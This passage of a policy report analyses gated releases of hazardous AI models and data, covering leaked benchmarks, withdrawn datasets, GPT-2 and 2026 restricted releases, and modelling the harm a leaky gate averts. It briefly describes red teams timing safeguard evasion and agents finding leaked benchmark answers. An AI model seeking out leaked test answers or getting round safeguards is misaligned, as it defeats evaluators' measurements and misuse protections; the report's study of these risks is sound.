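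Before defenders can use the time, they have to notice the leak. With GPQA, a set of science questions behind a click-through licence, researchers noticed only after AI agents had found copies with the answers. A simple precaution is to write a second set of equal difficulty at the start and keep it offline. If a model does much better on the released set than on the offline one, the released questions have probably leaked. Evaluators then need little delay from the gate, because they can switch to the offline set within days.

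A model that has memorised a hazard test looks more dangerous than it is, so in the meantime the error tends towards caution. The greater risk is that a developer who knows about the leak will dismiss a high score that reflects real capability.

Against a misuser who has already learned from the leaked answers, the remaining protection comes from DNA screening, disease monitoring and vaccines.

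## Do gates change how developers and researchers behave?

A gate may also influence people who could get around it. Users may learn from it that others in their field disapprove of unrestricted use. Its terms may give the owner legal grounds to have copies removed or to act against whoever shared them. Other developers may follow the example and restrict similar material. Any of these effects could outlast a leak, so defenders of gates say that even a leaky gate has value as a norm.

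### Do users respect a restriction they can ignore?

Some of the best evidence comes from withdrawn datasets, because researchers who could still find copies had to decide whether to use them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of photographs of well-known people's faces, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus. The owners withdrew both datasets in April 2019, amid criticism of how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

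Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets or material derived from them. Among those from 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the sample was typical, the totals for that year were roughly 270 and 365. They also reported in a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, that at least 135 papers used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal, many of them at prestigious conferences.

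This counts against the idea that gates work as norms. Academics who publish under their own names have reputations to protect, so we would expect them to care more about disapproval than anonymous misusers do.

But the owners had expressed little disapproval. Microsoft told a journalist it had taken its dataset down "because the research challenge is over", and the website then showed only filler text. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. Peng and colleagues conclude that withdrawals may have "limited normative influence" when owners don't make their reasons clear. Most later use was of derived datasets, and some of those users may not have known the original was gone. Work on some of the 2020 papers also probably began before the withdrawal.

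A clear notice doesn't stop everyone either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 397 retracted scientific papers and found that 53 per cent were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. The database that supplied the citations marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so citing authors could easily have checked. Still, the median paper received only one of these late citations, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. We can't tell how many citations the retractions prevented without knowing how many these papers would otherwise have received.

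Four years after DukeMTMC was withdrawn, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, said in its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* that authors should not use DukeMTMC-ReID, a widely used derivative, in their submissions. Nobody seems to have measured whether use then fell. For MS-Celeb-1M, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using the data in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. The two counts used different search methods, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

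### Legal grounds for removal

A legal claim can get a dataset removed after complaints about its quality have failed. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, tried for months to get Kaggle, a website for sharing data, to remove a collection of photographs that researchers were using to train models to detect strokes. It included pictures of celebrities and of people with a different condition, and Barnett told Kaggle it was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it online. He then traced four of the photographs to a dental journal, which complained about copyright, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the collection, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

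The licence on a gated model gives its owner grounds to object to unauthorised copies. LLaMA's gate still had some legal value after the model leaked, because Meta could tell hosting sites that the copies were unauthorised. It could not have made that complaint if it had published the weights under a licence that let anyone share them.

Licence terms work only against people who can be held to them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that dataset creators can't enforce their terms once third parties have the data. MS-Celeb-1M stayed available on a file-sharing network after Microsoft removed it.

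Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on the material. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on it. Only three kept that restriction, and the other 18 used licences that allowed commercial use. When users asked whether limits on a different dataset applied to models trained on it, a representative of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, said the project had no answer it could publish. Microsoft also took its licence offline along with the data, so later users had no official terms to consult. An owner who withdraws a dataset should leave the terms online, with the reason for the withdrawal.

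Sanctions against individuals seem much rarer than takedowns. No developer is widely known to have sued anyone for sharing a leaked language model.

### GPT-2 and the developers who followed

The most often cited precedent for restricting a language model is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Researchers usually published their models, but OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse. It released the rest in steps over nine months. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes this as the first of two times OpenAI broke existing norms. The second came a year later, when the company kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it.

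*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the episode, lists others who took a similar approach. The makers of GROVER, a model that could write and detect fake news, released it in stages. Hugging Face decided not to publish some of its internal models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) says he was concerned about the norms his decision would set for future releases.

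Leahy is probably the best individual case for the norm. He wasn't selling anything, and he gave up the credit for publishing. The companies on OpenAI's list may have had other reasons for caution, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that others had followed it.

Many people rejected OpenAI's example of withholding GPT-2. Within days of the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, with some accusing OpenAI of seeking publicity. Two students at Brown University published their own version of the model, partly to show that withholding it was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reports that Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised the delay. Salesforce then published a large model of its own,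 with an analysis of the risks to society.

More developers seem to have adopted the practice of explaining their releases than of restricting them. Having to write about misuse may help a developer notice a problem in time to fix it, but a written explanation doesn't prevent someone from downloading the model and misusing it.

The publicity may also have attracted people interested in misusing the model. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found some discussion of how to misuse GPT-2, which they attributed to the media coverage. The people involved showed little technical understanding, the discussion had declined by May, and there was no sign that anyone had acted on it. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release might do more harm if the model were more capable and easier to use than GPT-2.

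### Were the restricted releases of April 2026 imitation?

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later. OpenAI also restricted its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, that month. By 24 April, *TIME* was describing such releases as a new normal, according to *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

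This is weak evidence that a norm is spreading, because only two companies were involved and OpenAI does not seem to have been copying Anthropic. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reports that OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so it already had a gate before 7 April and did not build one afterwards. A company might bring forward an announcement within a week, but it is unlikely to train and test a model in that time.

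The gates also differed. Anthropic restricted its most capable model, while OpenAI restricted only a less guarded version of its flagship model. Access to that version was the top level of a much broader programme.

A better explanation for the two hacking models is that both companies were responding to the same capability. Their models were good at finding security flaws, and both companies could see that attackers would want them. This doesn't explain GPT-Rosalind, unless OpenAI had a general policy of restricting specialised models in hazardous fields.

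Tech Brew suggests a less flattering motive, rivalry, by introducing OpenAI's announcement with the words "Not to be outdone by rival Anthropic". A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how capable the model is. If rivalry was the main reason for the restrictions, the companies may drop them once customers are no longer impressed.

Some of the later restrictions followed government requests or orders, so they provide little evidence about whether developers restrict models because their peers do. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post quoting The Verge, says that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of business customers at the Trump administration's request. Anthropic had already withdrawn Fable 5 after a government order.

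OpenAI would probably have restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber even without Anthropic's example, though that example may have affected the timing and publicity. This weakens the case that developers copy each other's restrictions. But if developers restrict models for their own reasons, a leak at one company is less likely to make the others drop theirs.

### Rules for researchers

The rules that conferences set for authors show clearer evidence of copying. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors for statements on the wider effects of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers. In 2021 the conference added a checklist, which it presented as building on those statements. Its guidance for 2022 names "gated release of models" among the ways to reduce harm. ACL Rolling Review, which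 organises peer review for language-technology conferences, gives its authors almost exactly the same list in the same order, so one organisation must have copied the other, or both copied a third.

The NeurIPS code of ethics says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. NeurIPS also asks authors to describe their safeguards for high-risk models and data in its current checklist, and it rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. Authors therefore have to give safeguards at least some thought. But a code of conduct is among the weakest gates, and companies can release their most capable models without submitting a paper.

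Researchers in the survey who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were also more likely to support ethical review before publication. The rules may therefore partly reflect what concerned researchers already believed.

Journals have begun to accept gates too. In October 2025, *Science* published a paper in which Microsoft researchers and their partners showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that DNA suppliers' screening systems missed them. The team had spent ten months working confidentially to improve those systems, and published only after the suppliers had widely adopted the improvements. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers then restricted access to the most sensitive data and code.

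Applicants for the material must tell IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, their identity, employer and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and IBBIS can declassify it when the risk falls. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system and arranged for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. These arrangements address the problem Peng and colleagues found with the face datasets, where nobody remained responsible for the terms.

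Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. The precedent is important because scientists normally expect a published paper to include what others need to repeat the work. But it is a single paper, and Microsoft is describing its own project.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded controls on biological data more generally, with five levels based on how much the data might help an AI model learn something dangerous. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Higher levels cover data on how viruses cross between species and on what makes human viruses spread or cause severe disease.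 The top level covers data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains.

Bloomfield and colleagues offer some evidence that restricting data can work. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when other researchers trained it further on sequences from such viruses. Leaving data out therefore limits a model only as long as people who want to retrain it can't get the data. Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that some models predict how well a virus will spread from sequences alone, so the levels may need revision.

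The controls would apply only to newly created data, not to what is already on the open web. Because data could still leak, the proposal includes hidden identifiers that would help officials trace a leaked dataset to its source. For the most sensitive data, researchers would run their programs on a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check.

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues note in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) that more than 100 researchers had already backed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of such AI systems. That is good evidence of concern among scientists, but signing an appeal is much easier than giving up access to data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a similar January proposal to restrict biological AI tools. Neither proposal appears to be law anywhere.

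One objection is that such controls could slow the response to a new disease, a question raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This helps once people recognise the outbreak, but the first few days matter too, when nobody may know how serious it is.

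None of these schemes clearly imitates an AI developer's gate. Microsoft borrowed from how security researchers disclose software flaws, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2. Bloomfield and colleagues drew on protections for health records. Both fields restricted sensitive material long before anyone restricted a language model.

### Llama 2 and developers who publish anyway

Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use in July 2023, a few months after LLaMA leaked. The leak may have contributed to that decision, because the first model was already circulating with no obvious disaster, and Meta had less reason to guard the second.

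But there are other explanations. Meta had published most versions of OPT, an earlier language model, in 2022, so it was inclined towards openness before the leak. It also didn't depend on selling access to a language model, and it stood to gain if outside programmers improved its models. No public evidence shows what Meta would have done if LLaMA had stayed private.

Meta also kept part of the gate for Llama 2. People had to request the files and accept a licence and a list of forbidden uses. Meta had largely stopped choosing its users, but it still told them what was acceptable and kept legal grounds to object.

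Other developers, such as the Chinese makers of GLM 5.2, have published the weights of capable models while American companies restricted theirs. The norm seems to be strongest among companies that lose least by following it. A company that sells access through its own servers can vet the users of one model and keep selling access to the others, whereas a company that attracts customers by giving away its weights would have to abandon that strategy. Commercial interests may therefore be enough to explain why the first kind of company uses gates. A developer that restricted a model without government pressure, and lost heavily by doing so, would be much better evidence of a norm.

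### What happens to the norm after a visible leak?

A visible leak could weaken a norm by showing people that others ignore it and get away with it. The stroke datasets on Kaggle are a small example. Barnett had warned that one of them was unreliable, reporting that more than 100 research articles used it. According to Retraction Watch, a later preprint used the dataset and cited his figure to show that it was "widely adopted".

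A firm response might have the opposite effect, but the few known cases don't show whether it does. Meta only sent takedown requests and published its next model within months. Mistral's response was even milder. Anthropic investigated the reported intrusion into Mythos Preview, and both Anthropic and OpenAI kept restricting models.

There are too few cases, and too many differences between them, to tell whether the tougher response preserved the norm. Mythos was also a more dangerous model, and no copy of its weights had become public, so Anthropic still had something to protect.

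Withdrawn datasets could provide better evidence. Some owners removed theirs silently, while others left a clear warning. For example, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows a page for Tiny Images, a withdrawn collection of small pictures, with a notice that people should not use it. Researchers could count how often papers used each dataset before and after its withdrawal, and compare the change with that for similar datasets that stayed available. If use fell faster where the warning was clear, that would be fairly good evidence that researchers respond to norms, but weak evidence about people who want to do harm.

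## At what leak rate is a gate worth its cost?

No single leak rate determines whether a gate is worth its cost. A gate that leaks after a week can still prevent about half as much harm as one that never leaks, if half of the possible harm would come from people who won't use the leaked copy. If everyone who could do serious harm would use the leaked copy, the same gate prevents almost no harm.

A gate's value also depends on how soon an ungated equivalent appears, how fast defences improve and how much legitimate users lose. This section combines these factors in a simple algebraic model developed for this report. Nobody has measured most of the model's quantities, so the numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real gate.

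### The model

Suppose a developer has a hazardous AI model and can either publish it today or put it behind a gate.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *h* | Harm per month at the start, if the developer publishes openly |
| *d* | Adaptation rate: the proportional fall per month in the harm the material can do, as defences improve |
| *r* | Rebuild rate: the chance per month that an ungated equivalent appears, if none exists yet |
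| *l* | Leak rate: the chance per month that a gate that has held so far leaks in a way that makes the material widely available |
| *f* | Evasion share: the fraction of the harm possible under open release that remains possible after a leak |
| *c* | Loss per month to legitimate users because of the gate |

The leak rate leaves out breaches that let in only a handful of people, such as the one involving Claude Mythos Preview.

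All the rates are constant. If the leak rate is *l* per month, the average wait for a leak is 1/*l* months, and the chance that the gate is still holding after *t* months is e^(−*lt*). When *l* is small, it is close to the chance of a leak in any one month. It can also be larger than 1, as with a rate of 4 a month, which means an average wait of about a week.

Under open release, monthly harm starts at *h* and falls to *h*·e^(−*dt*) after *t* months, so the total over all future months is *h*/*d*. If defences adapt over 12 months (*d* = 1/12), the total is 12*h*.

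A gate that never leaks prevents all of this harm, but only until an equivalent appears. The chance that no equivalent exists after *t* months is e^(−*rt*), so the gate prevents *h*·e^(−(*r*+*d*)*t*) on average in month *t*. Over all months, this adds up to *h*/(*r* + *d*), or *d*/(*r* + *d*) of the total harm under open release.

Now suppose the gate can leak. After a leak, misusers can do a fraction *f* of the harm, so the gate prevents only the remaining 1 − *f*. The chance of a leak within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*lt*), so the harm prevented in that month falls by *f* times this chance. Adding up the months again gives:

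Amount of harm averted = [*h*/(*r* + *d*)] × [1 − *f*·*l*/(*l* + *r* + *d*)]

Share of harm averted = [*d*/(*r* + *d*)] × [1 − *f*·*l*/(*l* + *r* + *d*)]

The factor *d*/(*r* + *d*) is the share of harm that a perfect gate prevents. It is large if defences improve much faster than others can build an equivalent. If defences never improve, it is zero, because the gate then only delays the start of harm by a few months, and the harm continues indefinitely.

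The bracket containing *f* is the fraction of a perfect gate's benefit that remains after leaks. If leaks usually come after an equivalent has appeared, or after defenders have dealt with most of the danger, the bracket is close to 1 and the leaks hardly matter. If the gate leaks at once, the bracket is 1 − *f*, because the gate still keeps the benefit that comes from people who don't use the leaked copy.

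### Two worked cases

In case A, an equivalent appears after 6 months on average and defences adapt over 12 months. The 6 months is the short end of the range that Anthropic gave in June 2026, when it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. In case B, both times are 60 months, which might fit a specialised dataset that few teams could recreate and that defenders can't easily counter.

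| Average time to a leak | Harm averted if *f* = 0.5 | Harm averted if *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, no leak | 33% | 33% |
| Case A, about a week (*l* = 4) | 18% | 2% |
| Case A, 6 months | 27% | 20% |
| Case B, no leak | 50% | 50% |
| Case B, 24 months | 36% | 22% |

Even a perfect gate in case A prevents only a third of the harm, because an equivalent usually arrives before defenders have finished. Better security can't raise that figure, so a developer who wants to prevent more harm has to help defenders move faster.

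Better security averts the most additional harm when leaked copies are easy to use. If the developer in case A makes the gate last six months instead of a week, the harm averted rises from 18 to 27 per cent when *f* is 0.5, and from 2 to 20 per cent when *f* is 1.

A gate also has to hold for longer if an equivalent model or dataset is far off. With *f* = 1 and an average of 24 months to a leak, a gate keeps 86 per cent of a perfect gate's benefit in case A but only 44 per cent in case B. Two years of protection is long for a general-purpose model that others will match in months, but short for data that nobody else will produce for five years.

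When defences adapt more slowly, a gate can avert a smaller share of the harm but a larger amount. Suppose an equivalent takes 6 months, as in case A, but defences take 60 months to adapt, which may be closer to the case in biology. A perfect gate then averts only 9 per cent of the harm, but this is about 5.5 times the first month's harm, compared with 4 times in case A, because the danger fades more slowly while the gate holds.

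### Weighting misusers by the harm they could do

A developer should weight *f* by harm and not by headcount, because misusers aren't equally dangerous.

Suppose that after a leak, determined misusers do all the harm they would have done under open release (*f* = 1), while casual misusers do only a fifth of theirs (*f* = 0.2). If 90 per cent of misusers are casual, the average *f* per person is 0.28. With the one-week leak in case A, the gate would seem to avert 25 per cent of the harm.

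But suppose the determined 10 per cent would cause 90 per cent of the harm. The correct figure is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the gate averts only 4 per cent. The gate still deters most misusers, as its defenders say, but most of the danger comes from the people it does not deter.

Nobody has measured *f* for a leaked model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to offering a method. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. This one covers a hypothetical AI assistant that runs on a developer's server and is protected by refusals, automatic filters, identity checks and account bans.

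The developer first pays a red team, people who try to evade the safeguards, and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much time they will spend on it, and how their chance of success grows with time. The developer adds the evasion time to the time each attempt would otherwise take. The yearly risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage per success. Subtracting the risk without the assistant gives the assistant's "uplift".

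For example, suppose a novice needs 20 days of unrestricted help to have any real chance, and getting round the safeguards takes another 30 days. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only a fifth would persist for 50, the safeguards leave two-fifths of the harm, so *f* is 0.4. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

A developer could adapt this to a leak by timing how long novices take to find an unofficial copy, get it running and obtain useful answers. The result would probably be less favourable than for a hosted assistant, where people may have to keep finding new ways round the safeguards, so the evasion time grows with the number of requests. With a leaked copy, most of the effort comes at the start.

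The bigger limitation is that Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If determined misusers account for most of the harm, even a perfect estimate for novices covers only a small part of *f*. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, that a fixed number occur each year, and that an assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can err on the side of caution. They call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

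Clymer and colleagues simulated a case relevant to leaks, in which someone suddenly published a method that defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because serious attempts at misuse take time. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would therefore be in time.

The model in this section has no such lag, so it overstates how quickly harm follows a leak when misuse is a long project. The lag helps a developer who can cut off an access leak, but it helps much less after a copy leak or when a misuser needs only a few answers.

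### Adding the cost

Legitimate users lose *c* each month until an equivalent appears. That takes 1/*r* months on average, so they lose *c*/*r* in total. The gate is worth having if it averts more harm than this.

Suppose that a gate in case A costs legitimate users the equivalent of $1 million a month. A perfect gate is worth that cost if open release would initially cause more than $1.5 million of harm a month. The threshold exceeds $1 million because the harm shrinks as defences improve, while the cost to users stays the same. If the gate leaks after about a week, the threshold rises to $2.8 million a month when *f* is 0.5 and $25.5 million when *f* is 1. All three thresholds for the initial harm, *h*, scale in proportion to the cost to users, *c*.

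*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a similar comparison as a game. A laboratory chooses how to release a model, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit each flaw. In choosing, the laboratory weighs the defender's gains against its own losses from delaying the release. This represents software more realistically than a single adaptation rate does, but it assumes the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders rarely can.

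The hardest part of applying the test is measuring *h* and *c* in the same units, and nobody outside the companies seems to know how large *c* is. For an obscure set of questions about pathogens, *c* may be close to zero, and almost any reduction in harm would justify the gate. For a general hacking model that thousands of security teams want, *c* could be very large.

### When to drop the gate after a leak

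After a leak, the losses that legitimate users have already suffered should not affect whether the developer keeps the gate. The developer should keep it as long as the harm it still prevents each month, (1 − *f*) times the current monthly harm, exceeds its monthly cost, *c*. The rebuild rate doesn't matter because an equivalent would end both the gate's benefit and its cost.

Suppose the harm starts at 4*c*, *f* is 0.5 and defences adapt over 12 months. The gate is worth keeping while the current harm is above 2*c*, which lasts about eight months. If *f* is 0.92 instead, the current harm has to exceed 12.5*c*, so the developer should drop the gate as soon as it leaks.

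The figure of 25.5*c* applies to a developer who keeps a useless gate until an equivalent appears. If the developer opened the gate at the moment of the leak, *h* would need to exceed only 1.02*c*, because the gate worked perfectly for the first week and would impose no burden afterwards. If the developer took a month to notice the leak, the threshold would be 4.8*c*. Either way the benefit is small, about a quarter of the first month's harm. But the gate did poorly in this case mostly because the developer kept it too long, and critics of leaky gates could fairly complain about that.

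Developers often won't know how far a leak has spread. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments might restrain dangerous AI, suggests that authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group had the weights, but adds that verifying that nobody had made further copies would be extremely difficult. A developer who is unsure can use the average value of *f*. If the leak is equally likely to be contained (*f* = 0) or not (*f* = 0.92), the average is 0.46, and the gate is worth keeping while the current harm exceeds about 1.9*c*.

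The developer also has options between keeping the gate unchanged and publishing the files. Admitting many more defenders lowers *c* without giving casual misusers an official download. Takedown requests may lower *f*, and they are easier to justify while the restriction is in force.

### If the gate slows down defenders

So far we have assumed that the gate doesn't affect how fast defences improve. That is unrealistic if the gate keeps the model from people who would have used it to repair software.

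In case A, with a one-week leak and *f* = 0.5, the gate averts a little over two months' worth of harm at the initial rate. But each month it adds to the adaptation time adds another month's worth. If the gate slows adaptation from 12 months to just over 14, it does more harm than good, even before we count any other burden on legitimate users. A perfect gate would do more harm than good if it slowed adaptation to a little over 16 months. With a one-week leak and *f* = 1, slowing defenders by a single week is enough to make the gate harmful on balance.

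This calculation assumes that defenders never catch up on the work the gate delays. If they do catch up once they can get an equivalent model or dataset, the gate can slow them more before it becomes harmful.

A gate can also speed up defence, as Project Glasswing was meant to do. If the leaky gate with *f* = 0.5 shortened defenders' adaptation from 12 months to 10, it would avert about 33 per cent of the harm, as much as a perfect gate that didn't speed them up.

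*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents the closest published model, which compares how much restricting an AI model slows sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders. Each group finds a substitute for the restricted model at its own rate. If adversaries find one faster, restriction gives them more time with the capability than it gives defenders.

For example, suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of two a year and defenders at a rate of one every two years. After a year, an adversary has an 86 per cent chance of having found one and a defender has a 39 per cent chance. Publishing the model would add 14 percentage points to the adversary's chance and 61 to the defender's. Commey doesn't conclude from this that developers should publish. At the same rates, publishing would add slightly more to the adversary's capability than to the defender's if the model were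 five times as useful for attack as for defence. It would also give the model to casual misusers who would never have found a substitute.

He also calculates how likely selected defenders are to have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of once every two years and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of four a year, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. A longer head start barely helps, because adversaries usually find a substitute first, within months.

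Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18 per cent of them. A head start for defenders followed by public release was best in 31 per cent, publishing the weights with removable safeguards in 44 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in the remaining 7 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. Controlled access was best in 8 per cent of combinations when he narrowed the range of assumptions, and in 32 per cent when he widened it.

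The pattern is more informative than the percentages. Controlled access did best when casual misuse was severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes (a low *f* and a low *r* in this section's terms). Like a leaky gate, removable safeguards could be worthwhile because they stop some casual misusers, even though experts can strip them out. But Commey's head start for defenders doesn't account for the possibility that a defender leaks the model.

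### More people, sooner leaks

The leak rate depends partly on how many people the developer admits. If each of *N* people independently has the same small chance *p* of causing a leak in a year, the monthly leak rate is *Np*/12, so admitting twice as many people doubles it.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from three secrets that came out. He wanted to show that hoaxes involving thousands of people, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that.

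| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

If 5,000 people had access to a gated model, the lowest estimate would imply an average wait of 49 years for a leak, and the highest would imply about 10 months. This range matters little in case A, because an equivalent would usually appear before the leak. Even with *f* = 1, the gate would avert between 24 and 33 per cent of the harm.

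Real gates can leak much faster than Grimes's estimates imply. At the highest estimate, about 196,000 people would need access for the average wait before a leak to be one week. LLaMA leaked within a week, and Meta had presumably approved far fewer people. Sharing a model file is easier than exposing a scandal, and the person who shares it may think it harmless or even generous.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) objects that Grimes based his estimates only on secrets that came out, which makes people seem worse at keeping secrets than they are. His three cases also have little in common. Researchers published the Tuskegee results openly in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM.

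Hagen also complains that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of only the people who knew. This error has the opposite effect, making the estimated leak rate too low. If only 300 of the agency's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the true rate per person would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to show that big conspiracies fail even if their members are very discreet. A developer who used his lowest estimate to plan a gate would be making an optimistic assumption.

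Hagen reports another objection, from the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets hadn't taken part in them. Hagen thinks this is slightly overstated, since they worked for the institutions involved. For a gated model too, *N* must include people the developer never approved, such as contractors.

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, an online comment by nmrqip (2016), also pointed out that the formula failed when the number of people changed over time. It implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk from each period. Another commenter in the same thread raised an objection that still stands. They doubted that anyone could draw a general value from three estimates when one was more than fifty times the others.

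The corrected method suits AI gates better, because developers often admit more people over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied it to a growing group. At the paper's lowest leak rate, an imaginary hoax by public health bodies would take 740 weeks to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, but 97 weeks if it also had to include the rapidly growing number of Covid researchers.

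Grimes also uses the chance of at least one leak in a period as if it were the leak rate for that period. Since a chance can't be greater than 1, his 2016 formula, which works in years, never gives more than one leak a year on average, however many people know the secret. The 2021 version works in weeks, which raises the limit to one leak a week. Multiplying *N* by *p*, as above, avoids the limit.

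Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. At Grimes's lowest rate, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with only a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Gates with very few users may also go years without a leak, though a developer would be unwise to rely on that rate.

Once a gate is very leaky, admitting more people does little further damage. In case A with *f* = 0.5, doubling the number of users lowers the harm averted from 27 to 24 per cent for a gate that lasts six months on average, but only from 17.6 to 17.2 per cent for one that lasts a week. Developers should therefore be strict when a gate has a real chance of holding, but they have little reason to be strict about which defenders get a model they expect to leak almost at once.

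### Are the rates really constant?

Assuming constant rates is convenient, and Commey and Grimes also do it, but a leak or an equivalent is rarely as likely in the first month as in the tenth. Building an equivalent takes several steps, so it is unlikely in the first few weeks and becomes more likely later.

The opposite extreme is to suppose that each event happens on a fixed date.

| Case, with *f* = 1 | Harm averted, constant rates | Harm averted, fixed dates |
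|---|---|---|
| Case A, no leak | 33% | 39% |
| Case A, leak after about a week | 2% | 2% |
| Case A, leak after 6 months | 20% | 39% |
| Case B, leak after 24 months | 22% | 33% |

The biggest difference is in case A with a leak after six months. If the leak and the equivalent arrive on the same day, the leak does no damage, whereas with constant rates the leak often comes first. The formula may therefore underestimate the value of gates that last for months, but this hardly changes the conclusion about gates that leak within days.

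When the leak rate is uncertain, putting the average rate into the formula can understate a gate's expected benefit. Suppose a developer thinks a gate is equally likely to last about a week (*l* = 4) or never leak (*l* = 0). In case A, with *f* = 1, the average rate of 2 gives 4 per cent. The correct figure is 18 per cent, the average of the results for the two rates (2 and 33 per cent). Most of the expected benefit comes from the possibility that the gate never leaks.

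### Are the events independent?

A leaked model can help other developers build an equivalent sooner. If the rebuild rate doubles after a leak, the gate in case A, with a one-week leak and *f* = 0.5, averts 11 per cent of the harm instead of 18 per cent.

The most dangerous models may also leak soonest, because thieves will try harder to get them. If so, a developer who estimates the leak rate from harmless models and the harm from the most dangerous ones will overestimate the gate's value. Commey also warns that his calculations exclude shocks that affect everyone at once. One example would be a new training technique that made every public model better at hacking.

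Attackers also respond to defences. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw, and the attack may not be worth attempting if the defender will probably find the flaw first or repair the damage soon afterwards. If attackers behave this way, *h* isn't fixed, because better defences reduce the number of attempts as well as their success. A gate that gives defenders time for repairs may then achieve more than the formula suggests.

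### One catastrophe or many small harms

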